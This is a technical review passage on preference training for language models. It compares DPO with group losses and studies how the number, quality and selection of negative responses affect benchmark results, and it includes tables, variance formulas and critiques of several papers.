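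The second row differs from the all-pairs loss described earlier because it also pairs good responses with each other and bad responses with each other. The second-best response is the positive in two pairs and the negative in a third, so much of its gradient cancels. If the batch size stays the same, six pairs per prompt also mean more training steps than one pair, which may explain part of the worse result.

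Two other methods that used all four responses also did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. InfoNCA, which trains the model to match a distribution computed from the scores, reached 14.8 with Mistral and 15.9 with Llama. A version of GRPO that used the fixed UltraFeedback responses reached 10.1 with Mistral and 8.2 with Llama.

The best results, 20.3 and 20.1, came from a weighted version of MPO that gives more weight to responses whose scores are far from the prompt's average. Unequal weights lower the effective number of negatives, so the weighted version should have a noisier gradient than plain MPO. It probably did better because very good and very bad responses provide a stronger signal.

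In a further experiment, the instruction-tuned versions of the two models generated their own responses, five per prompt in the main runs. A reward model picked the best two as positives and the worst two as negatives. With Llama, MPO scored 49.0 and DPO 40.3; with Mistral, MPO scored 28.2 and DPO 26.8. But Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figures from an earlier paper, so differences in the training data could explain part of the gap.

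With the same Llama model, the win rate rose as the number of responses per prompt went from two to eight. Gupta and colleagues attribute the increase to the additional suboptimal responses. But if they split the larger groups as they did in the main runs, half of the additional responses were positives.

### The bias theorem

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a certain bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of preferred responses per prompt. The proof sets the number of rejected responses equal to the number of preferred ones, so it's easy to read the result as being about both.

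The theorem concerns any measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. Let $\mu_{\mathcal A}$ be the average of this attribute over all acceptable responses, and $\mu_\theta^{(n)}$ its average over the responses of a model trained with $n$ positives and $n$ negatives per prompt. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\left|\mu_\theta^{(n)}-\mu_{\mathcal A}\right|\le\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt n}$$

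where $\sigma_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the attribute's standard deviation among acceptable responses to any one prompt. The proof assumes that such a limit exists, that the positives are independent draws from the acceptable responses, and that the model can represent the true distribution.

For one prompt, the average attribute of $n$ independent positives has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt n$. Its expected distance from the true mean can't exceed that standard deviation, which gives the bound for that prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the theorem, and no step uses the negatives.

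The assumptions fit the experiments poorly. UltraFeedback's positives are the above-average responses from a few models, not random draws from all acceptable responses. The proof also assumes that the trained model's average equals that of the positives it saw. Imitation training might come close to this, but the set-level loss doesn't require it. Gupta and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that this loss reaches its minimum when the negatives' probabilities fall to zero. How the model then divides its probability among the positives doesn't affect the loss, so a model that always gave the shortest positive could still have a loss of zero.

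Even if the assumptions held, there would be little bias to remove. Suppose the length of acceptable responses has a standard deviation of 100 words. The bound is then 100 words with one positive per prompt and 50 with four. But the bias is defined on the average over all prompts, so errors in opposite directions cancel. With UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts and one positive each, the typical error would be about $100/\sqrt{64{,}000}$, or 0.4 words.

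### GroupDPO: five objectives in one setup

Leng and colleagues compared DPO with the group-mean, set-level, all-pairs and softmax losses under the same conditions. They collected responses from sixteen models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and sorted them into positives and negatives by reward-model score. They dropped prompts where the two groups' scores overlapped.

The experiments used one Gemma model and two OLMo models. The two smaller models were trained on eight positive and eight negative responses per prompt, and the 32-billion-parameter model on half as many to save computation. The scores below are averages over 15 benchmarks (13 for Gemma) in mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

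| Training | Gemma 4B | OLMo 7B | OLMo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after imitation training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Further imitation, positives only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Group mean | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| Set-level | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

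With the OLMo models, every group loss beat DPO trained on a random pair, by 2.4 to 3.5 points for the smaller model and 1.0 to 3.1 for the larger. Gemma showed no gain. Leng and colleagues conclude that groups consistently outperform single pairs, a stronger claim than the Gemma results support.

Most of the improvement was in mathematics. For OLMo 32B, the mathematics average rose from 52.8 with DPO to between 57.7 and 59.8 with the group losses. On the other benchmarks, DPO averaged 59.0, and three of the four group losses scored lower. Leng and colleagues used the mathematics benchmarks to choose the checkpoint to evaluate, so those scores may be slightly inflated for every method.

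Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one in DPO removed much of the advantage of training on groups, leaving between 0.4 and 1.5 points on OLMo 7B. On OLMo 32B, only the set-level and all-pairs losses still outperformed DPO with this pair. Training on a single pair also takes far less computation, but finding that pair still requires generating and scoring all the candidates.

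In a separate experiment, Leng and colleagues had Qwen3-4B generate eight answers to each mathematics problem during training. An automatic check of the final answer labelled each one positive or negative. The model averaged 45.7 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with DPO, and 46.6 to 47.6 with the group losses. The gain is smaller than for OLMo, but the negatives are more realistic because they are the model's own mistakes.

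### What happens as the group grows

Leng and colleagues varied the group size for OLMo 7B. Each loss used the $\beta$ that had worked best for it with eight responses on each side. With one response on each side, all four losses reduce to DPO, so the first row shows their DPO result at the same $\beta$.

| Positives + negatives | Predicted variance | All pairs, β = 2 | Softmax, β = 2 | Set-level, β = 5 | Group mean, β = 15 |
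|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 s² | 48.5 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 43.3 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 s² | 50.6 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 45.4 |
| 4 + 4 | 0.5 s² | 51.7 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| 8 + 8 | 0.25 s² | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.2 |

Scores rose until the group size reached eight, then mostly levelled off. With the all-pairs loss, successive doublings added 2.1, 1.1 and 0.3 points. The predicted variance falls by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 s² over the same steps, so the gains shrank at about the predicted rate. The set-level loss followed a similar pattern, with gains of 2.9, 1.5 and 0.8 points.

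This agreement is probably closer than the data justify. There are no repeated runs, and the softmax score at the largest size fell from 50.9 to 50.0 between step 900 and the end of training. The choice of $\beta$ also favours large groups. With two responses on each side, the group-mean loss scored 45.4, lower than DPO at its own best $\beta$, so part of that curve's steep rise comes from using a $\beta$ that suited only the larger groups.

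Some of the gain from larger groups may also come from how the responses were selected. Leng and colleagues describe their groups as the top $k$ and bottom $k$ responses by score. If the smaller groups were also chosen this way, the step from 1 + 1 to 2 + 2 replaced a random pair with responses that were further apart in quality. The fairer baseline would then be DPO on the best and worst responses, which scored 50.5. The all-pairs loss scored 0.1 points higher than that with two responses on each side and 1.5 points higher with eight. Larger groups would also include more responses from the middle of the range, which could help to explain why the scores levelled off.

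The group-mean loss collapsed in recommendation when it had fifteen negatives, but here it kept improving up to eight. Possible reasons include the smaller number of negatives, the additional positives and an extra loss term that rewards the positives directly.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) used a different training method, Direct Nash Optimization, and found no trend in win rate as the number of samples per prompt increased. The method repeatedly builds preference pairs from a model's own samples and a stronger model's answer, then trains on them. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, taking 1, 3, 5 or 7 samples per prompt gave length-controlled win rates between 43.90% and 45.96%. The number of selected pairs rose from 6,733 with one sample to 68,819 with seven, so the seven-sample run also made many more updates.

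### The likelihood term that prevents collapse

Most of the GroupDPO results depend on an addition to the loss. For a single pair, the full loss is

$$-\log\sigma(u^+-u^-)-\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the positive, and the implicit rewards use log-probabilities divided by length in the same way. The second part is the *likelihood term*. It is the ordinary imitation loss on the positive, and Leng and colleagues set its strength, $\alpha$, to 1.

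A DPO step can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss, and limits that influence. The likelihood term instead pushes up the probability of the chosen response, regardless of the gap between the two.

In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the positive's score gradient had length 3, the negative's had length 5 and their inner product was 12, so the positive lost probability. If these are gradients of the length-normalised log-probabilities, then at the start of training with $\beta=2$ the DPO part has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the likelihood term adds another 1 on the positive's side. The positive changes by 2 × 9 − 12 = 6 and the negative by 2 × 12 − 25 = −1, so the positive gains probability and the negative loses it, as intended.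 As the model learns to order the pair correctly, the DPO weight shrinks and the likelihood term makes up more of the update.

Removing the term cost DPO 2.7 points on OLMo 7B and 7.2 on Gemma, but it ruined the group runs. These are the scores for OLMo 7B at $\beta=2$, with eight responses on each side for the group losses:

| Loss | With the term, end of training | Without it, earlier checkpoint | Without it, end of training |
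|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.3 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Group mean | 47.8 | 42.2 | 2.1 |
| Set-level | 51.2 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 50.0 | 46.1 | 8.8 |

The earlier checkpoints for the group losses are from steps 200 to 300, out of 1,139. By the end, these models answered almost nothing correctly. It's unclear why the single-pair DPO model didn't collapse too. Averaging over a group makes the gradient steadier, but if the gradient's average direction lowers the probability of good responses, this may just lower it more reliably.

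Without the likelihood term, none of the group losses was clearly better than DPO, even before the collapse. The advantage of groups in this setup therefore depends on the likelihood term, which uses only the good responses. That term also benefits from the larger group, because the model imitates eight good responses per prompt instead of one. Imitation alone scored 42.7, so it can't explain the whole result, but it may have contributed. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B's own answers, however, groups kept an advantage without the term, scoring 44.1 to 46.6 against 43.5 for DPO.

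### Fitting sixteen responses into memory

Training a network normally requires storing its intermediate values, called activations, until the software has computed the gradient. A group loss depends on every response at once, so a straightforward implementation keeps the activations for all sixteen responses in memory. This is one reason earlier experiments with text used small groups.

Leng and colleagues avoid the problem with the chain rule. If a loss $\phi$ depends on the implicit rewards $u_1,\dots,u_n$, its gradient is

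$$\nabla_\theta\phi=\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta u_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial u_i}$$

The coefficients $c_i$ depend only on the values of the implicit rewards, which the model can compute without storing activations. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on every response without storing activations, and record each $u_i$.
2. Calculate the coefficients from the formula for the chosen loss.
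3. Run the model on the responses again in small batches, this time storing activations. Compute the gradient of $c_iu_i$ with $c_i$ held constant, add it to the running total and free the memory.
4. Update the model once the total includes every response.

In the spider example, the softmax coefficients are the weights in the earlier table of losses, with a minus sign for "Eight", the answer that training should make more likely. Once the software has these five numbers, it can process each answer separately and still get the exact gradient.

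This method requires an extra forward pass for each response. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the computation, or less if the software already repeats forward passes to save memory. In tests on a single GPU, the method's memory use stayed almost constant as the group grew, while the straightforward method often ran out of memory with large groups or long responses.

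Splitting the group into separate pairs also saves memory, but eight positives and eight negatives make 64 pairs, so the model has to process 128 responses instead of 16. The coefficient method processes each response twice and computes gradients only the second time. Its gradient is exact only at the current parameters, which is enough for optimisers such as Adam, but the software must recalculate the coefficients at every step.

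### Holding the positives fixed

The variance formula shows how much the extra positives could matter in GroupDPO. Going from one positive and one negative response to eight of each lowers the predicted variance from 2 s² to 0.25 s². Going to one positive and eight negatives lowers it only to 1.125 s², half as large a reduction. Leng and colleagues didn't run that combination, so their curve can't separate the effect of extra positives from that of extra negatives.

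Some of the experiments described earlier did keep a single positive. With random negatives from Nectar, going from one negative to three raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.7 points. In the MPPO experiment, comparing the positive with three negatives at once, rather than with one, raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.5 points. In Gupta and colleagues' ablation, the results were flat or worse.

A more recent experiment added negatives to two fixed positives. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 mathematics problems with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. They measured the average share of correct answers over 32 attempts per problem, on four benchmarks. Another experiment in the same paper kept the total at three solutions and varied the mix. The two share a run, so it's possible to put them side by side:

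| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of 32 attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 43.16 | 66.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 44.56 | 68.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 44.11 | 67.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 43.46 | 66.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 43.19 | 65.95 |
| 0 | 3 | 42.50 | 65.47 |

Adding one negative raised accuracy by 1.40 points, but adding a second lowered it by 0.45. Adding a third positive raised accuracy by only 0.30 points. With two negatives, adding a second positive raised accuracy by 0.92 points. Using only negatives gave the lowest score.

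Each row is a single run. In the paper's main experiment, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 points across five random seeds, so the changes are unlikely to be seed noise. The benchmarks also add uncertainty, because two of the four have 30 and 40 questions but count as much as the larger ones.

It would be a mistake to read these results as a direct test of the factor 1 + 1/K. Cheng and colleagues don't subtract a negative from a positive. Their loss gives the implicit reward $u(y)$ of each response its own target:

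$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(u(y)-\big[r(y)-\beta\log\hat Z(x)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response, 0.1 for a wrong one with a readable final answer, and 0 for one without a readable final answer. $\hat Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over 24 responses from the reference model. If half of those responses are correct and the rest have a reward of 0, then $\log\hat Z$ is about 4.31 at the paper's $\beta$ of 0.2. The target is then to double the probability of each correct response and cut that of each wrong one to about 1/75 of its starting value. The gradient for each response is proportional to its distance from the target in log probability, so at the start of training a wrong response gets about six times the weight of a correct one.

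The model also trains on the 24 reference responses and 16 that it generates during training. One added negative is therefore about one in 43 of the responses for a prompt by the end, and the run with no added negatives still contains many wrong answers. For 37% of the problems, at most one of the 24 reference responses was correct. One more response among so many can't reduce gradient noise much, so the benefit must come largely from its content.

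The size of the benefit also depended on the rest of the training data. Without the reference responses or older generated ones, adding one negative to the two positives raised accuracy by 0.33 points, from 42.37 to 42.70, averaged over five seeds.

Cheng and colleagues then compared different kinds of negatives by adding one negative per problem to the same two positives. They labelled some of the wrong solutions by hand as either near-correct (mostly valid reasoning with a single local error) or clearly invalid.

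| Added negative | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of 32 attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | 66.69 |
| Clearly invalid | 42.64 | 62.66 |
| No readable final answer | 43.19 | 66.59 |
| Readable but wrong final answer | 44.80 | 68.91 |
| Near-correct | 45.18 | 70.61 |

Near-correct negatives raised accuracy by 2.02 points, while clearly invalid ones lowered it by 0.52. This 2.54-point gap between using one near-correct negative and one clearly invalid negative was larger than the effect of any change in the number of negatives in this study.

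## Choosing a few negatives from a large pool

If one near-correct solution can help more than several clearly wrong ones, the number of negatives worth using should depend on how a pipeline picks them. Image-text models are good for testing this because any photograph that doesn't match a response can serve as a negative, which makes the pool very large.

### Picking three images out of 118,000

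Li and colleagues designed MISP-DPO to reduce hallucination, which here means describing things that aren't in the picture. They take about 5,000 examples from a human feedback dataset, each with an image, a prompt and a preferred response. They pair each response with three wrong images from COCO, a collection of 118,000 everyday photographs.

The method first runs CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable vectors. For each candidate image, it combines the image vector with the prompt vector and subtracts the result from the same combination for the right image. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then processes this difference. Candidate $i$ gets the score

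$$s_i=\frac{e_i}{\max_j e_j}+\frac{v_i}{\max_j v_j}$$

where $e_i$ is the error in rebuilding the difference and $v_i$ is the total size of the active features. A large error means that the candidate differs from the right image in an unusual way. Large activations mean that it differs strongly in ways the autoencoder has learned to recognise.

The method picks images one at a time, because the three with the highest scores could all show the same mistake. At each step, it adds a bonus to every remaining candidate's score, equal to a constant times one minus the candidate's cosine similarity to the closest image already picked. Suppose the constant is 1 and two candidates remain. The first has a score of 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, for a total of 1.55. The second has a score of 1.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, for a total of 2.0, so the method picks the second.

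Li and colleagues also use *importance weights*. The softmax gradient over the whole pool is an average in which each image counts in proportion to its probability $p$ under the implicit rewards. If the images come from another distribution $q$, multiplying each one's contribution by $p/q$ corrects the average. In their reply to reviewers, they prove that the corrected estimate is unbiased and that its mean squared error is at most

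$$\frac{L^2\,w_{\max}}{K}$$

where $L$ limits the length of each gradient difference and $w_{\max}$ is the largest value of $p/q$. The error bound shrinks as 1/K, like the negatives' share of the variance in the earlier formula, but a poor choice of $q$ can multiply it. The proof assumes independent random draws from $q$. The greedy procedure doesn't draw images that way, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover it.

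They trained three models and averaged the relative improvement over the untrained model across five benchmarks:

| Negative images | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO on text pairs only) | +21.1% | +3.9% | +13.1% |
| Three random | +22.2% | −0.4% | +8.6% |
| Three selected | +30.1% | +5.4% | +19.9% |

On the two Qwen models, adding three random images was worse than adding no negative images, while the selected images helped on all three models. These averages combine measures with very different scales, so individual benchmarks show the size of the effect more clearly. The next table gives accuracy on HallusionBench and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (lower is better) for the two Qwen models.

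| Negative images | 7B, accuracy | 7B, hallucination | 3B, accuracy | 3B, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered copy of the right image | 67.4 | 14.9 | 62.9 | 21.3 |
| Three random | 70.2 | 16.7 | 65.0 | 16.7 |
| Three most similar to the right image | 69.8 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 19.8 |
| One cropped, one diffusion-made, one selected | 70.4 | 13.5 | 64.0 | 17.7 |
| One diffusion-made, two selected | 69.5 | 12.5 | 65.2 | 14.6 |
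| Three selected | 71.2 | 11.5 | 65.5 | 13.5 |

The three selected images did best in every column, but not by much. On HallusionBench they beat random images by 1.0 and 0.5 points. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the gaps there are five and three questions. On a further benchmark, MMVP, the paper reports that the 3B model scored 74.25 with random images and 72.00 with selected ones, but the reply to reviewers reverses these two scores.

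One reviewer objected that the first row has one negative while the others have three, and that two of the rival strategies contain images that MISP-DPO itself selected. The reviewer asked for a comparison with one negative each, but Li and colleagues declined, saying this would change the training dynamics. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain over one negative comes from better images and how much from having three of them.

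In another test from the reply, replacing the softmax loss with a simple average lowered the 3B model's HallusionBench accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 points for using random images. Averaging was also the weak point in the DynamicPO experiments on recommendation.

### Why five images did worse than three

Li and colleagues varied the number of selected images and got the best performance with three. One or two were too few, and five lowered the HallusionBench score, which they attributed to redundant or low-quality images. A reviewer found this explanation puzzling because the selection procedure is meant to avoid redundancy. Li and colleagues replied that the two or three strongest kinds of mismatch cover most of the variety available for a given picture, and that later picks repeat them.

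Repeating a negative can make the gradient noisier. If we start with three independent, equally weighted negatives and add two copies of the first, that negative then has three fifths of the total weight, and the effective number of negatives drops from 3 to 2.3. In the equal-variance formula, the gradient variance rises from 1.33 s² to 1.44 s².

An 8% increase seems too small to explain a visible loss of accuracy. Two other changes could contribute. The copies shift the average gradient towards one kind of mistake, and under the softmax loss, the starting weight on the image comparison rises from 0.75 with three negatives to 0.83 with five, while the weight on the accompanying text pair stays at 0.5. The drop could also be chance, since the published tables don't show how much results vary between seeds.

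So the peak at three may be specific to this pool and this way of picking negatives. Computing the CLIP vectors, training the autoencoder and choosing the images took only 33 minutes on one GPU.

### Measuring overlap with a determinant

MISP-DPO judges redundancy from CLIP's representations of the images, but for training, two negatives are redundant if they change the model in the same way. *MASS-DPO* (Surana, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes everyone who worked on MISP-DPO, addresses this kind of redundancy directly. It picks the subset of each prompt's negatives that maximises the log-determinant of a Fisher information matrix for the Plackett-Luce model.

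With several parameters, the Fisher information described earlier becomes a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. Leaving out the factor $\beta^2$, the information in one choice is

$$F=\sum_i p_i\,(s_i-\bar s)(s_i-\bar s)^{\top},\qquad \bar s=\sum_i p_i s_i$$

The sums run over the positive and the chosen negatives, $s_i$ is the score gradient of response $i$, and $p_i$ is its probability of winning. The determinant of $F$ is large only if the responses spread out in every direction. A design that maximises this determinant, which statisticians call D-optimal, gives the smallest region of uncertainty around the estimated parameters.

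For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the score gradient is (0, 0) for "Eight", (2, 0) for "Six", (2, 0.2) for "Six legs", (0, 2) for "Twelve" and (−2, 0) for "None", and every response in the set is equally likely to win.

| Negatives | Determinant of $F$ |
|---|---|
| "Six" | 0 |
| "Six", "Six legs" | 0.006 |
| "Six", "Twelve" | 0.593 |
| "Six", "Twelve", "Six legs" | 0.505 |
| "Six", "Twelve", "None" | 1.5 |

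With two negatives, the determinant is proportional to the squared area of the triangle formed by the chosen response and the two negatives. "Six" and "Six legs" are so similar that the triangle is very thin, so adding "Six legs" to "Six" contributes almost nothing, while adding "Twelve" contributes a hundred times as much. Adding "Six legs" as a third negative lowers the determinant, because a single choice provides little information about the differences between nearly identical alternatives.

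In practice, $F$ has a determinant of zero because a real model has far more parameters than a prompt has responses, and a pool has too many subsets to try them all. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which applies the log-determinant to whole preference pairs for safety training, uses standard methods for both problems. It builds a matrix with one row per selected pair, whose entries combine the strength of each pair with the overlap between pairs. It adds a small constant to the diagonal, then repeatedly selects the pair that raises the log-determinant most. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses a D-optimal design to choose prompts, keeps the vectors manageable by treating only the last layer of the network as trainable.

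Surana and colleagues tested their selection method on two recommendation datasets (LastFM and MovieLens) and two multiple-choice datasets (MedMCQA and QASC), using three model families. They report that it matched or beat the accuracy of existing methods in every case, with "substantially fewer negatives". The reduction probably comes mostly from the recommendation datasets, because a MedMCQA question has only three wrong options.

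In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar recommendation with a different approach. They sample many answers to a prompt from a model, then compare using the lowest-scoring answers as negatives with using representatives of distinct clusters. In their theory, covering the clusters can be an optimal way to select negatives.

All these methods violate the variance formula's assumption of random draws, because they choose a subset that covers every direction. If nine tenths of a pool are versions of "Six", training on random draws pushes mostly against "Six", while a diverse subset gives it the same weight as a mistake that occurs once. Equal weighting could be better or worse, depending on whether the model's rare mistakes matter as much as its common ones.

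Careful selection also doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* studied the related problem of choosing preference queries for DPO on a model's own fresh responses. Picking the most uncertain queries had a negligible advantage over picking at random for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following.

### Many candidates, one negative

A large pool can also supply a single negative. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated up to 400 responses per prompt but trained on one positive and one negative. K was always 1, so averaging over negatives can't have reduced the noise. The extra candidates took computation to generate and score but didn't enter the loss.

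Xiao and colleagues used Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in an instruction-tuned version and a base version that they fine-tuned on example conversations. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. The usual method is to generate about five answers per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They kept this pairing but generated more answers. As the pool grew, none of the four models improved steadily, and most got worse. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 23.8 before preference training. The last column is calculated for normally distributed rewards, where σ is their standard deviation for one prompt.

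| Candidates per prompt | Win rate | Expected position of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2 | 1.2σ below the mean |
| 20 | 46.9 | 1.9σ below |
| 60 | 43.0 | 2.3σ below |
| 400 | 42.0 | 3.0σ below |

To see which end of the pool caused the trouble, they picked seven reward positions for each prompt: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings, for 84 models in total, using 200 candidates per prompt. A smaller set of runs with 400 candidates gave the same picture:

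| Rejected response | Chosen: highest reward | Chosen: 2σ above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2σ below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1σ below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1σ above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2σ above | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean is crucial. The exact position may matter less than that, because in the first column rejected responses anywhere from the mean to 2σ below it scored within a point of the best, and the losses came at the extremes. The earlier table is consistent with this reading, since the win rate was highest with 20 candidates, where the lowest response sits near 2σ below the mean.

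A policy understandably learns little from a rejected response almost as good as the chosen one, but it is harder to explain why the very worst responses also work poorly. Xiao and colleagues point out that the reward gap between the best and worst of $n$ candidates keeps growing with $n$, roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and argue that a large gap saturates the DPO loss. But they use the reward model's scores in the loss, whereas DPO uses implicit rewards. These all start at zero, so the loss can saturate only once the policy has learned to tell the two responses apart.

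Perhaps the policy learns to separate the best answer from the worst very quickly, since the worst of 400 may be broken or off-topic, and the pair's weight then shrinks to almost nothing. Consistent with this, best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest training loss of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked, though their win rates were poorer. Easy negatives caused a similar problem in recommender systems.

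Xiao and colleagues' final recipe pairs the highest-reward response of all $n$, as the chosen one, with the lowest-reward response of five random candidates, as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response 2σ below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2σ below, which is still within the range that worked well. With this recipe, results improved on all four models as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for the instruction-tuned Llama.

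The rule for choosing the negative never changed, so the improvement came from the positives. It was also modest for the amount of text involved. The strategy's reported score was 49.1 with 400 candidates, and the usual recipe's was 45.2 with five. Xiao and colleagues also quote another team's DPO run on the same model, which had already reached 48.2 with five candidates.

### How much the rejected responses matter

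In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses one at a time. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only by imitation, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

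| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is worst | Rejected varies, chosen is best |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen responses added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected ones moved the score by at most 2.9. On a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, the figures were 5.7 and 1.7. In another test, widening the quality gap by swapping only the rejected responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while raising the quality of the chosen responses at a constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

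Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that DPO is heading towards. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, with independent draws from each. DPO in effect trains a classifier that sees two responses and guesses which was the chosen one. The true odds in favour of $y$ over $y'$ are $\pi_w(y)\pi_l(y')$ to $\pi_w(y')\pi_l(y)$. The loss is lowest when $u(y)-u(y')$ equals the logarithm of these odds, so $u(y)$ must be $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant. Solving for the policy gives

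$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the chosen answers to the spider question are "Eight" 90% of the time and "Six" and "Ten" 5% each, the reference model gives all three the same probability, and $\beta=1$. If the rejected answers are "Eight" 10% of the time and "Six" and "Ten" 45% each, the final policy answers "Eight" 98% of the time. If the rejected answers are instead 10% "Eight", 80% "Six" and 10% "Ten", the final policy answers "Eight" 94% of the time. The two sets of negatives are very different, but the policy changes little because they differ mainly on answers that are rarely chosen.

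The same argument works for any number of negatives K. If a group has one draw from $\pi_w$ and K from $\pi_l$, the chance that a given response is the positive is proportional to $\pi_w/\pi_l$, so the softmax loss has the same optimum with fifteen negatives as with one. This extension is original to this report and assumes a model flexible enough to reach the optimum. More negatives from the same source can bring training closer to that optimum but can't change it. Selecting negatives changes $\pi_l$, so it can also change the optimum.

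### What negatives add to imitation

Pan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the best responses without using any negatives, which gives an estimate of how much negatives help. On UltraFeedback, this model scored 35.8, compared with 36.5 for DPO with the worst responses as negatives. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 and 20.9. If using any negatives adds one or two points on this benchmark, a third or fifth random negative is unlikely to add more. Extra negatives could still add more than that, because a less noisy gradient could also help the model learn from the positives.

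They also tried drawing the negatives from the current policy during training, which gave 37.6 and 19.0, close to imitation alone. Their theory predicts this for small $\beta$, because unjudged samples from the policy contribute little on average except a pull towards the reference model.

Other results fit less well with the idea that rejected responses hardly matter. In Xiao and colleagues' runs, changing only the rejected response moved the win rate by as much as 21 points. Most of that effect comes from using excellent responses as the rejected ones, and Pan and colleagues' formula also implies that training learns nothing when $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ coincide. The two studies do disagree about the very worst responses, which carried a 7-point penalty in Xiao and colleagues' runs but did best in Pan and colleagues' table, though Pan and colleagues used the worst of five responses rather than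 the worst of 400. In the middle of the range, where both studies have data, the rejected response's position made little difference.

A further experiment by Pan and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They mixed in rejected responses that the model had generated itself, without changing the average quality of the chosen ones. When these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger gain than from any change in the quality of the rejected responses. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was only 1.9 points. The source of the rejected responses may therefore matter more than their quality, at least when the chosen responses are good.

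How much it helps to have any negatives also depends on the test. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, DPO with the worst responses scored 62.2 and imitation alone scored 57.1, a much larger gap than on AlpacaEval 2. In the GroupDPO experiments, where most of the improvement was in mathematics, DPO on one random pair beat imitation of the positives by 5.8 points on OLMo 7B. TruthfulQA and mathematics questions both have definite wrong answers, and a model that only imitates good responses never sees a wrong answer marked as wrong.

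## More negatives or more prompts for the same budget

The factor 1 + 1/K describes a single prompt. With a fixed budget, every extra negative for one prompt uses a response that could have gone to another prompt. New prompts reduce every part of the noise, including the part from the positives.

Suppose that every response costs the same, the prompts are independent, and every prompt has the same average gradient. A budget of B responses then covers B/(K+1) prompts, and the average gradient over the batch has variance

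$$\frac{s^2(1+1/K)}{B/(K+1)}=\frac{s^2}{B}\cdot\frac{(K+1)^2}{K}$$

| Negatives per prompt | Prompts for 60 responses | Variance per prompt | (K+1)²/K | Variance of the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 s² | 4 | 0.067 s² |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 s² | 4.5 | 0.075 s² |
| 3 | 15 | 1.33 s² | 5.3 | 0.089 s² |
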